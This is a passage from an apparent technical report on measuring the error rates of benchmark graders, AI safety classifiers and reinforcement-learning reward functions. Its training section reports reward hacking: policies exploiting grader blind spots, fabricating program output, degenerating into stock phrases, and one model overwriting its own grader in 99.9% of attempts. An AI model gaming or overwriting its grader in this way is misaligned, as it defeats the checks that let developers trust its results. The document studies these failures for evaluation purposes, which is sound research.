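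By this measure, the grader agrees with a physician about as well as another physician does. But physicians agree with each other only modestly, which limits how strongly this result supports the grader. The comparison also can't show whether the rubric contains the right criteria, and missing criteria probably explain why HealthBench's grading failed to detect many of the errors that Farrow and colleagues planted.

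Disagreement between labellers limits how well any grader can appear to do. Suppose two people each label 90% of outputs correctly and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the outputs. A perfect grader would agree with either of them on only 90%, so a tester who trusted one person's labels would report a 10% error rate for the grader, even though the labeller made all the errors.

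Having two people label each output exposes these mistakes, and the labellers can then discuss the outputs they disagree on. Many studies don't have enough people for this. Of the 49 healthcare studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, 13 used no human validators, and the other 36 used a median of three.

### Patches that maintainers would not merge

Sometimes people and a grader disagree because they are judging different things. In a March 2026 study, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four software maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks from their own projects and decide whether they would merge each one. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests.

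The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided every merge rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. This is the same score correction as before, applied to the maintainers, with a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1, which assumes that they never accept a bad patch.

After this adjustment, the models' test scores averaged 24.2 percentage points higher than their merge rates. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

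The maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't fix the problem, broke other code, or was poorly written. The tests were never meant to check style, so the result doesn't mean that half of the passing patches are wrong. METR recorded the reasons separately, so readers can count only the failures that matter for their use.

The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch, but METR told them the patches had passed the tests, which may have made them more lenient. But the models had only one attempt, while a human developer can revise a patch after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results may not hold for current models.

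METR also checked whether the tests had rejected valid patches. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches from 27 tasks that had failed the tests, and found a valid patch for only one task (3.7%). Because the sample is small, the true share could be as high as 19%.

### Errors that people overlook

Human labellers miss some bad outputs, often the same ones the grader misses. Suppose a grader rejects 80 of 100 bad outputs and accepts the 20 with the subtlest mistakes. If a labeller catches the 80 obvious cases but only five of the subtle ones, the labels show 85 bad outputs. The grader rejected 80 of those, so its specificity appears to be 94% when it is really 80%. Li and colleagues point out that agreement with human labels doesn't show whether a grader is accurate or misses the same mistakes as the labellers.

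Missing code is easy to overlook when reading a patch. Yao and colleagues describe a SWE-Bench Pro task that requires the music server Navidrome to store each album's image files in its database. GPT-5.6 Sol's patch added a field for them to the program but never created the database column. It passed because the only graded test checks that a scan finds a file called "cover.jpg". Running the program's database tests, however, produces a missing-column error.

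People also tend to trust the grader when it disagrees with a model. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the graders of a benchmark for reviving old software. At least 24 of them caused the graders to reject correct work, and the researchers had at first blamed the model in 27 of the 28 cases. They now recheck the benchmark whenever several independently written programs agree with each other but not with the reference.

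Labellers make fewer mistakes if they can run code, look up sources and compare outputs with a reference. To measure how much they overlook, a tester can mix a few outputs with confirmed errors into the sample and count how many the labellers catch.

### Three audits of DeepSWE

Audits without human labels can produce very different estimates, as they did for DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 tasks that the start-up Datacurve built from scratch. Epoch AI describes the benchmark's hand-written graders as checking what a program does instead of how its author implemented it. Three audits estimated how often these graders accept a wrong patch, and their headline figures are 0.3%, 43.5% and 0.9%.

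The percentages differ partly because they are shares of different totals. In its own audit, Datacurve had ten model configurations attempt each of 30 randomly chosen tasks three times, for about 900 attempts. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the task. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that DeepSWE's graders accepted wrong patches 0.3% of the time and rejected correct ones 1.1% of the time, but it did not state the denominators.

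The same article reports that the graders for SWE-Bench Pro accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, with an overall error rate of 32%. The overall rate is about the sum of the other two, which would happen only if both were shares of all attempts, so they probably are. DeepSWE's 0.3% would then be about three of the 900 attempts.

Rajan looked only at patches that had passed, as did Yao and colleagues. To make the three audits comparable, the table gives each result as a share of passes. Datacurve's share is an estimate that assumes 45.7% of attempts passed, as in Yao and colleagues' data.

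| Audit | Passing patches judged wrong | Share of passes | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datacurve | about 3 | about 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Yao and colleagues | 1,240 of 2,848 | 43.5% | 19.9% |
| Rajan | 12 of 1,344 | 0.9% | not measured |

On the same footing, Datacurve and Rajan nearly agree, and Yao and colleagues' figure is about 50 times higher.

The audits also covered different patches. Yao and colleagues used version 1.0 of the benchmark. Rajan used version 1.1, took patches from five of the highest-scoring models, and left out tasks that had already been fixed or excluded. These choices probably lowered Rajan's figure but are unlikely to explain most of the fifty-fold gap.

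The standard of proof seems to matter much more. In Rajan's data, the figure is 40% counting every patch that differed from the reference on a stated requirement, 3.5% counting only those that two models both judged wrong, and 0.9% counting only those that the final, stricter review confirmed.

Yao and colleagues required less confirmation. One failed test was enough if a single reviewing model classified that test as valid. Some of the failures they found are clearly real. One task requires a cookie store that works anywhere the web library httpx accepts cookies. Nine patches passed the official tests but crashed when a program supplied the store for a single request.

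In other cases the reference contained a choice that the task description left open. One task adds a flag showing whether a text window is following new entries. The description doesn't specify the flag's value when automatic scrolling is off. The reference sets it to false, but all 30 passing patches that Yao and colleagues examined set it to true. They attributed this difference to the task description and did not count it against the patches. By their rule, 29 of the 113 tasks had at least one requirement that the description didn't state and most models missed.

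Their own results suggest that such judgments are unstable. A version of their method that reuses tests written for one patch on all the other patches for the task rejected 64.0% of the same 2,848 passes. The two versions agreed on only about 56% of the patches (kappa of about 0.15). The version that reuses tests doesn't review each failure separately, so it is probably less reliable, but a kappa this low is still a reason for caution about the 43.5%.

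Datacurve's low figure also deserves caution, since the company was auditing its own product and relied on a language model's judgment. On SWE-Bench Pro, Datacurve found false acceptances in 8.5% of all attempts, while Yao and colleagues found them in 15.0%. The two audits' figures differ by less than a factor of two on that benchmark, but by a factor of about 60 on DeepSWE. Datacurve's judge may have been more lenient towards DeepSWE, or Yao and colleagues' method may be harsher on tasks with short descriptions, which leave more to interpretation. OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken can't settle this, because it is a share of tasks, not attempts.

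Zhang and colleagues tested the DeepSWE graders by removing one block of changes from each reference patch. On 36 of 106 tasks, a reference with a block missing still got full marks. Some of those blocks may not matter to the task, and models may rarely leave out the same changes, so this doesn't give an error rate for real patches. But it suggests that the tests leave part of the work unchecked on many tasks.

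None of the three audits used human labels to decide which passing patches were wrong, although even a small number would narrow the range of plausible error rates. If experienced developers labelled 30 randomly chosen passing patches and found none wrong, the 3/*n* rule would put the error rate below about 10%, ruling out a rate of 43.5%. If they found ten wrong, a rate of 0.9% would be untenable. The developers would need to record whether each faulty patch breaks a stated requirement, breaks one that a competent reader would infer, or only differs from the reference, because the audits disagree about this distinction.

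## Safety classifiers and rare harmful inputs

A safety classifier can make the same two mistakes as any other grader, but harmful inputs are rare. Most chatbot users never ask for anything dangerous, so even a classifier with a low false rejection rate can block many more harmless requests than harmful ones.

The four checks also apply to safety classifiers, with some changes. The tester replaces the reference solution with plainly harmless requests, which the classifier must allow, and the empty attempt with plainly harmful ones, which it must block. Matched pairs of requests that differ in one detail replace the mutants. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a developer's account of its own classifier, gives the example of arson and fire investigation. Requests about both use words such as "accelerant", but only those about arson are harmful. Red-teamers, people who try to get harmful material past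 the classifier, supply the counterexamples. For the human check, people label a sample of real traffic.

Researchers in this field usually call a false rejection a "false positive", and they use "recall" to mean the share of harmful inputs that the classifier blocks.

### Why most blocks can be wrong

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier has a false acceptance rate of 5% and a false rejection rate of 0.5%. The classifier blocks 95 of the harmful requests and about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the requests it blocks are harmful.

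The table shows the same classifier on a million requests with different shares of harmful ones.

| Share harmful | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 2,500 | 99.5% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 4,950 | 65.7% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 4,995 | 16.0% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |

The first row is what a balanced test set measures. The last column is the classifier's *precision*, and *PreAct-Bench* (2026) gives a formula for it at any share of harmful inputs. Writing *h* for that share, *c* for the share of harmful inputs blocked and *r* for the false rejection rate:

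precision = *h* × *c* / (*h* × *c* + (1 − *h*) × *r*)

When harmful requests are this rare, catching more of them barely improves precision. Even if a classifier blocked all 100, only 2% of its blocks would be correct. For half of the blocks to be correct, the classifier could wrongly block only about one in 10,500 harmless requests.

The classifier can still be useful despite its low precision. In the example, it reduces the number of harmful requests that get through from 100 to 5, but it also blocks one in 200 harmless requests. That may be worthwhile if the harmful requests are about nerve agents, but not if they are about swearing. A person who has to review every block will read about 54 blocked requests for each harmful one.

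Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and similar harms. On English test sets that were about half harmful, its precision (the share of flags that were right) was between 95.7% and 100%, depending on the category. On a platform where 1% of messages are harmful, precision could be as low as about 8% to 20%, depending on the category, if each error rate took its worst plausible value. In three of the six categories the service flagged no harmless messages, but each category had only about 115 of them, so the true false-positive rate could be as high as 3.2%. For social engineering, even the measured error rates give a precision of about 18% when 1% of messages are harmful.

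Some common scores, such as ROC AUC, can't reveal how precision changes when harmful inputs are rare. ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful input above a random harmless one. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) points out that ROC AUC stays the same while precision varies more than tenfold with the share of attacks.

Raw error counts can also mislead when harmful inputs are rare. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports 1,482 wrong flags and 360 misses on a test in 17 languages. The error rates are similar, about 6% for false rejections and 7% for false acceptances, because only 16.6% of the test responses were harmful. The counts alone would make the classifier look far too strict. The developer also used the classifier's failures on this test to generate more training data, so the result may be optimistic.

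Harms also differ in how common they are. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) suggests multiplying a model's failure rate in each category by how often that category appears in real conversations. This estimates how often users will encounter each failure, but it ignores severity, so rare requests about nerve agents would get almost no weight.

### Choosing the threshold

Most classifiers give each input a score and block inputs that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful inputs but also more harmless ones.

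*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off for a classifier built on Llama 3 8B that reasons before giving a verdict. The table shows averages over nine test sets.

| False rejection rate | Harmful inputs blocked |
|---|---|
| 15.3% (default threshold) | 76.9% |
| 5% | 46.0% |
| 3% | 32.2% |
| 1% | 13.8% |

At a false rejection rate of 1%, the same model blocked 40.0% of harmful inputs without reasoning, almost three times as many as with reasoning. Yet reasoning usually improved overall accuracy. Reasoning pushed scores towards 0 or 1, so mistakes got scores nearly as extreme as correct verdicts, and moving the threshold couldn't separate them. Anyone comparing classifiers should therefore use the false rejection rate they can tolerate.

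A classifier can score inputs well and still give wrong verdicts because its threshold is in the wrong place. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) gave small models matched pairs of safe and unsafe situations. Qwen3.5-2B ranked the situations correctly in 288 pairs where its verdicts were wrong, and it called both situations safe in 280 of them. LFM2.5-VL-3B had 250 such pairs and called both situations unsafe in 211. Adjusting the thresholds to the test data reduced these numbers to 194 and 182. But a threshold adjusted this way depends on the proportion of unsafe cases in the test data, so it may not suit real traffic.

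If a classifier has a third option besides passing or blocking an input, for example referring it to a person, its error rates depend on how that option is counted. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports a false rejection rate of 11.70% if referrals count as blocks and 1.51% if they don't, for the same run. The share of attacks caught is 94.77% with referrals counted as blocks and 0.80% without. Neither pair of figures shows that the system sent 68.5% of all its test traffic to a reviewer, so it's better to report how many inputs the system passed, blocked and referred.

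### Harmless lookalikes

Classifiers tend to wrongly reject harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. XSTest, an early test for this, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes XSTest as a test of whether a classifier relies on keywords. A classifier that does might block a question about killing a Python process.

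Later test sets measure false positives more finely. NotInject, for example, contains harmless prompts with varying numbers of words typical of *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that one classifier, Granite, wrongly flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. For Llama Guard 4, the rates were 0% and 2.65%.

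Tuzhykov had language models write harmless versions of harmful messages, keeping most of the words but removing any request for money, pressure or secrecy. The service classified both messages correctly in 93.3% of 149 pairs. It flagged 5.8% of all the harmless versions but none of the 358 warnings, accounts of past incidents and everyday messages. A test set of only everyday messages would have shown no false rejections.

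The twins need checking for the same reason that mutants do. Another model judged that 38 of the 71 "harmless" twins in a first batch written by Gemini still contained the harmful element, so Tuzhykov had them rewritten. If they had stayed in the set, the service would have lost marks for flagging them correctly.

Harmless lookalikes also need to match the form of the attacks. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) notes that tests of encoded prompts use harmful content, while tests of over-blocking use plain text. Neither kind of test shows whether a classifier blocks an innocent question just because it is encoded.

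A test of a safety classifier needs harmful examples as well as harmless ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that three versions of LlamaGuard allowed 97% to 99% of harmless prompts but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of harmful ones. A test using only harmless prompts would have ranked them among the best.

### How many examples a low error rate needs

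By the 3/*n* rule, a developer needs about 3,000 harmless examples without an error to show with 95% confidence that a classifier's false rejection rate is below 0.1%. If the classifier wrongly blocks one example, the requirement rises to about 4,700. A classifier with a true rate of 0.05% meets the target but would still make at least one error in 3,000 examples about 78% of the time, so the developer should plan for a larger sample. XSTest has only 250 safe prompts, so even a classifier that blocks none of them can't be shown to have a rate below about 1.2%.

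Harmless examples are easy to get because almost all real traffic is harmless. The tester can run the classifier on a large random sample and have people read only the blocked inputs.

Measuring false acceptances is much harder. In the example with a million requests, someone would first have to find the 100 harmful ones. It helps to label a larger share of the inputs that score just below the threshold and weight the results, but this misses harmful inputs that the classifier scores very low.

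Most testers therefore rely on written or generated examples, which may be easier to detect than real ones. The service Tuzhykov tested caught 93.6% of the harmful messages written by Claude and 89.5% of those written by Gemini. It caught only 19 of 28 (67.9%) written by Qwen, a model Tuzhykov kept out of the main set. The sample is small, but it suggests the main results are too favourable.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

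Anthropic has published detailed evaluations of classifiers that guard its Claude models against requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system with one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Both learn from examples that a language model generates from written rules about what is and isn't harmful.

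An early version withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, Claude.ai. For a later version, aimed at chemical weapons, the researchers chose the thresholds that blocked the most attacks within three limits on false rejections:

- at most 0.5% extra on longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations;
- at most 5% on single questions from WildChat;
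- at most 5% extra on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

With these thresholds, the classifiers raised the share of attacks refused from 14% to over 95%. They also raised the refusal rate on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6 points.

The average combines very different rates for different users. The classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam benchmark, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, which has much harder science questions. A working chemist would probably be wrongly blocked far more often than a typical user. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes.

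*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. A first stage that needs little computing checks every conversation and passes about 5.5% of them to a second classifier, so a false alarm at the first stage uses extra computing time but doesn't block anyone. The researchers compared four designs. In the table, a serious breach is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

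| Design | Serious breaches per million attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final version ran on live traffic for a month without blocking anything, and it would have refused 0.050% of that traffic. No one labelled these refusals, but the share of traffic wrongly refused can't be higher than 0.050%. The test didn't measure how many harmful requests the classifier missed.

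Cunningham and colleagues compare the new design's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from the earlier paper. But the refusal rate for their own version of the older design was only 0.073%, so the new design accounts for little of that drop.

The breach rates are also uncertain. The final version's rate comes from one breach in about 198,000 attempts. If its true rate were the same as the oldest design's, there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing one breach or none. The red-teamers faced different questions and bounties in some rounds. The clearest gain is that the final version needs about 3.5% of the oldest design's extra computing.

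A classifier can protect a conversation only if it is running and its blocks take effect. One apparent defeat of the 2025 system happened because a deployment fault kept sending text after a block. Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were also off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

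### New topics and other languages

Publicly available classifiers have done less well in independent tests. Young tested ten, and the most accurate, Qwen3Guard-8B, fell from 91.0% accuracy on public prompts to 33.8% on 145 new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by only 6.5 percentage points.

Young suggests that some classifiers had seen the public prompts in training. The new prompts may also be harder, since many present a harmful request as business or research. The public set included hundreds of harmless conversations, but only 10 of the new prompts were harmless. The drop therefore mainly reflects missed attacks, and 10 prompts are too few to measure false rejections.

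A classifier can also look strict on one test and lenient on another. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guard models and found that Google's ShieldGemma models blocked safe content much more often than they let unsafe content through. On NotInject, ShieldGemma flagged nothing, so neither result alone shows whether it is strict or lenient in general.

A classifier's verdicts can also depend on the language of the input. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) measured how often translation changed the verdicts of six smaller classifiers, beyond the changes seen in a control test. This excess ranged from 0.8 percentage points for French to 3.2 for Amharic. Amharic was the only language in a non-Latin script, which may partly explain its higher figure. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test in African languages, every family of models scored highest in English.

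The service that Tuzhykov tested caught 92.6% of harmful messages originally written in Ukrainian and 88.6% of those in English. But it also wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless Ukrainian messages, compared with 1.3% in English. Testers therefore need both harmful and harmless examples in every language the classifier supports.

### Graders of harmful compliance

Researchers also use graders to decide whether an attack has worked, meaning that the model gave the harmful help requested. The measured success rate therefore depends on the grader as well as the model.

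In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight language models sort the same 900 replies into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the reference grader on 78.0% of them, but calling every reply a refusal would have given 71.6% agreement. Llama never chose "compliance", which the reference grader chose 128 times, so it would have given an unsafe model a perfect safety record.

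On another 900 replies, the measured compliance rate ranged from 1.0% to 24.8% depending on the grader. Most of the spread came from three small models that labeled compliant replies as evasive. Bin Safi recommends publishing how many times each grader used each label, which takes no extra work and would have exposed the problem. The reference grader may be too lenient as well. On a small sample, people labeled about 28% of replies as compliant, while the reference grader labeled about 15% as compliant.

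Counting evasive or useless replies as harmful causes the opposite error. In one set of replies, the reference grader found that 16.9% complied and 52.0% did not refuse. Counting every non-refusal as a successful attack would roughly triple the reported number of successes.

A low error rate per reply may not be enough, because some attacks collect up to 10,000 replies to a request and count as successful if the grader flags any of them. A grader that wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless replies will flag at least one of 10,000 harmless replies about 63% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that, on one model, one such attack had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after correction for the grader's false alarms.

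For that study, people labelled 6,642 replies that an automatic grader had flagged as harmful, and judged only 1,437 of them harmful. Four other graders did little better than chance on a balanced subset. The sample left out every reply the first grader considered safe, including most plain refusals, so these results describe difficult cases and can't show how many harmful replies that grader missed.

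Graders can also react to style. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the style of the replies made a grader miss up to 24 percentage points more of the harmful ones.

### When policies disagree about harm

People can disagree about whether a useless answer is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts malicious code that doesn't run as harmful, because the model tried to comply. Sharma and colleagues award points for specific technical content, to test whether an attacker would learn anything, although their red-teamers still scored well with long answers that contained little useful information. Either standard can be reasonable, but the first measures a model's willingness to help and the second the danger of its answers.

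*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language-model judges were less reliable on financial advice than on explicit harms such as violence. Policies depend on the service. *HaloGuard 1.0* notes that a consumer chatbot and a research tool may need different thresholds. Anthropic's chemical-weapons classifiers must flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher, even if the hidden message is innocent, while another company might call the same block a false rejection.

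A change in what a platform considers harmful can alter a classifier's error rates even if its verdicts stay the same. Tuzhykov treats a bystander's report of ongoing abuse as harmful, because a moderator should see it. The service flagged 68 of 107 such reports. Across all languages, it also flagged 18 of the 1,153 messages labelled harmless, a false rejection rate of 1.6%. On a platform that considers the reports harmless, those 68 flags would be errors and the false rejection rate would be 6.8%. Tuzhykov reports results for these messages separately, so a platform with a different policy can recalculate the rates.

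## Reward functions under training

Reinforcement learning uses a grader's verdicts to change what a model produces, whereas a benchmark uses them only to describe existing outputs. As training goes on, the model gives more of the answers that the grader accepts, including wrong ones, so the grader's error rates measured before training may soon stop applying.

Suppose that in 100 attempts at a task, the policy gives 50 right answers, ten copies of one wrong answer, and 40 other wrong answers. The grader accepts the right answers and the ten copies and rejects the rest. Its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is 80%, for a Youden's index of 0.8. Training makes the rejected answers rarer. If they disappear and the accepted answers keep their proportions, 83% of attempts are right and 17% are the repeated wrong answer. The grader now accepts every attempt, so its specificity and Youden's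 index are both 0. The observed pass rate is 100%, and the reward no longer favors right answers over the remaining wrong one.

### Random and persistent errors

The ten copies are a *persistent* error, because the same wrong answer earns the same reward every time. *Random* errors vary by chance from one attempt to the next, so they partly average out over many attempts. A grader that accepted every wrong answer 20% of the time would also have a specificity of 80%. But if it always accepted right answers, training would still favour them, because they would earn the reward more often.

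Weak test suites mostly make persistent errors, since the same program normally gets the same result each time it runs. Language-model judges can make both persistent errors and errors that vary from run to run.

### How much random error training tolerates

Most of the studies described here use a training method called GRPO or a close relative. The policy makes several attempts at each task, and training moves it towards attempts that scored above the group's average and away from those that scored below it. Rad and colleagues worked out how random grading errors affect this process. Write *w* for the share of the policy's answers that are wrong, *J* for the grader's Youden's index, *σ* for the standard deviation of the rewards and *η* for the learning rate. In the simplest case, *w* changes at the rate

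d*w*/d*t* = −*η* × (*J* / *σ*) × *w*²(1 − *w*)²

Everything on the right except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* decides whether the policy improves. If *J* is above 0, wrong answers become rarer, though more slowly when *J* is smaller. If *J* is below 0, wrong answers become more common until they dominate. If *w* is 1, the policy never solves the task, so training has no correct attempts to reinforce and nothing changes.

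Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python tasks while randomly flipping verdicts. Before training, the model was 12.8% accurate on separate validation tasks.

| Youden's index | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
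| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change fits the theory. At an index of 0.3, false acceptances were also more harmful than false rejections. The theory predicts that, given enough time, every grader with a positive index leads to the same final accuracy, but the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, when those with noisier graders still had lower accuracy. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. With this penalty, the theory predicts that random errors also lower the final accuracy.

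Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how well training tolerates random grading errors. They trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and reversed the test results for some whole groups of attempts. With accurate grading, the model passed an average of about 89% of the tests on validation problems. Reversing up to 20% of the groups lowered this average by less than one percentage point, reversing 30% lowered it by about two, and reversing 40% lowered it much more. The estimates are imprecise, and the true effect at 20% could be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

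Reversing whole groups does little harm because a reversed group pushes the policy in exactly the opposite direction from a correct one, which weakens the average push. If a share *f* of groups is reversed, the average push is 1 − 2*f* times its normal strength, or 60% at *f* = 0.2. Errors in grading individual attempts can instead scramble the order within a group. At a 10% error rate, the best validation score was 89.1% with whole groups reversed and 86.4% with individual attempts reversed, compared with 90.0% with accurate grading. These comparisons rest on only a few runs each, but they suggest that the damage doesn't depend on the error rate alone.

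Plesner and colleagues redrew the errors each time a problem came up, which they say doesn't model a grader's persistent blind spots. So their result can't show that a test suite that wrongly accepts 20% of bad programs is safe to train on.

### False acceptances that a policy can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* tested the effect of persistent errors by building them into an otherwise perfect grader. The policies trained on adding and subtracting long decimal numbers. With accurate grading, their success rate rose from about 20% to about 90%.

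Random errors and persistent false rejections mostly delayed learning. In an extreme test, the grader rejected every correct answer written in English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while an OLMo model learned to add repetitive English words that caused errors in the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

Persistent false acceptances did lasting damage to training. When the grader accepted answers that were close but wrong, its false acceptance rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50 of 500. Almost every attempt then earned the reward, and progress stalled.

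Other graders accepted any answer that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report that final accuracy was 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% for accurate grading. The policy could open with "Certainly" and still do the sum correctly, but when the word was "python", it learned to write code it could not run and make up the output.

The damage depended mainly on how common the rewarded habit was at the start of training and whether it tended to occur with correct answers. A common habit that tended to occur with wrong answers caused collapse, while a rare one usually died out because the policy got more reward by answering correctly.

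The initial error rate was a poor predictor of how training turned out. The grader that accepted near misses originally did so in both directions. When the researchers narrowed it to accept near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low, it made fewer false acceptances at the start but led to worse results. The one-sided reward seems to have taught the policy to overshoot or undershoot.

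Such failures also happen with graders that nobody has deliberately broken. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that accepted answers because they opened like a piece of reasoning. During training against this judge, 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Against another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

### Training on weak and strong tests

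The built-in errors in these experiments may be easier to exploit than the gaps in a real test suite. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured the effect of real gaps by training pairs of policies on the same 250 MBPP tasks, with the same settings and random seeds, and varying only the tests that supplied the reward. One policy in each pair used MBPP's original tests, about three per task, while the other used only the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per task. Zhang ran this comparison with five seeds for 400 steps, first on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and then on two other models of similar size.

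Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and ran the original and extra tests on them. A task's *leakiness* was the share of programs passing the original tests that failed the extra ones. This check takes little computing, and it predicted well which tasks would produce false rewards. For the Qwen model, the rank correlation between a task's leakiness and its share of false rewards during training was 0.80 (1 would mean an identical ordering). Controlling for task difficulty barely changed the correlation. On tasks the check had marked as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others.

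A program that fails the extra tests isn't always wrong, since those tests have faults too. Zhang therefore examined all 2,821 false rewards in the Qwen runs, using written rules that a person approved task by task to exclude failures caused by faulty tests, invalid inputs, differing conventions or time limits. That left 1,342 programs (47.57%) that were wrong. The share was 68.84% under an earlier version of the rules, so a tester who counts every failure on the extra tests as a wrong program can greatly overstate the problem.

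| Model | Rank correlation with leakiness | False rewards that paid for wrong code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.80 | 47.57% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3 billion | 0.81 | 45.37% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.70 | 62.78% |

The Llama figure had the least checking, and some of its failures were programs that Python couldn't parse.

Despite this wrong code, the weaker tests did little measurable harm. On 292 held-out tasks, the Qwen policies trained with the stronger tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher on average than those trained with the weaker tests, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang had decided in advance that a gap of 1.5 points would matter, and the interval's upper bound was below that for all three models. However, the weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points.

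The policies don't seem to have learned to exploit the gaps. False rewards made up 14.5% of all rewards in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The untrained models already wrote most of the same wrong programs, and a scan found no signs of deliberate cheating. When a right program and a wrong one both pass, they earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor the wrong one. This is similar to the example of 100 attempts, where the accepted wrong answer stayed but didn't spread at the expense of the right one. It also shows a limit of the theory for random errors, which predicts that wrong programs will die out when the test suite has a positive index, whereas these persisted.

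### Why the result doesn't clear weak tests in general

The held-out gap is small partly because training raised the Qwen policies' held-out pass rates by only 1.6 to 2.9 points. The data can't rule out a loss of 0.75 points, which would be about a third of that gain.

The models were also small and the programs short. A policy can exploit a gap in the grader only if it sometimes produces a bad answer that the grader accepts, and stronger models produce more of these. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, Rajan's newer attacker broke more than twice as many tasks as the older one. Long tasks also give a policy more room for shortcuts, and MBPP has no long tasks.

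Four hundred steps may also be too few for exploitation to develop. Zhang trained the DeepSeek and Llama models in new 800-step runs on the same 250 tasks and again found no growth in false rewards. This is fairly strong evidence that false rewards did not grow for DeepSeek, but Zhang would probably have missed a four-point rise in the Llama runs.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) trained a larger model, with 9 billion parameters, on the more realistic work of fixing bugs in real projects from SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks. About a quarter of the patches that passed the tests were wrong. Training with added tests that caught about a quarter of these wrong patches lowered the reward by 13 points. But regrading the patches of a policy trained without the added tests lowered its reward by about as much, which suggests that the new tests made the reward more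 accurate without doing much to change how the policy wrote code.

That agrees with Zhang's finding, but both studies concern tests that the policy can't alter. The result can be far worse when a policy can overwrite its own grader. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a small model, Phi-4-mini, came to overwrite its grader in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

### Wrong fixes in training data

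Graders also shape training when they are used to select the examples a model learns to imitate. SWE-smith, a project that generates coding tasks, released 5,016 records of agents fixing bugs after using them to train a model called SWE-agent-LM-32B. The project had kept each record because the agent's patch passed the task's tests.

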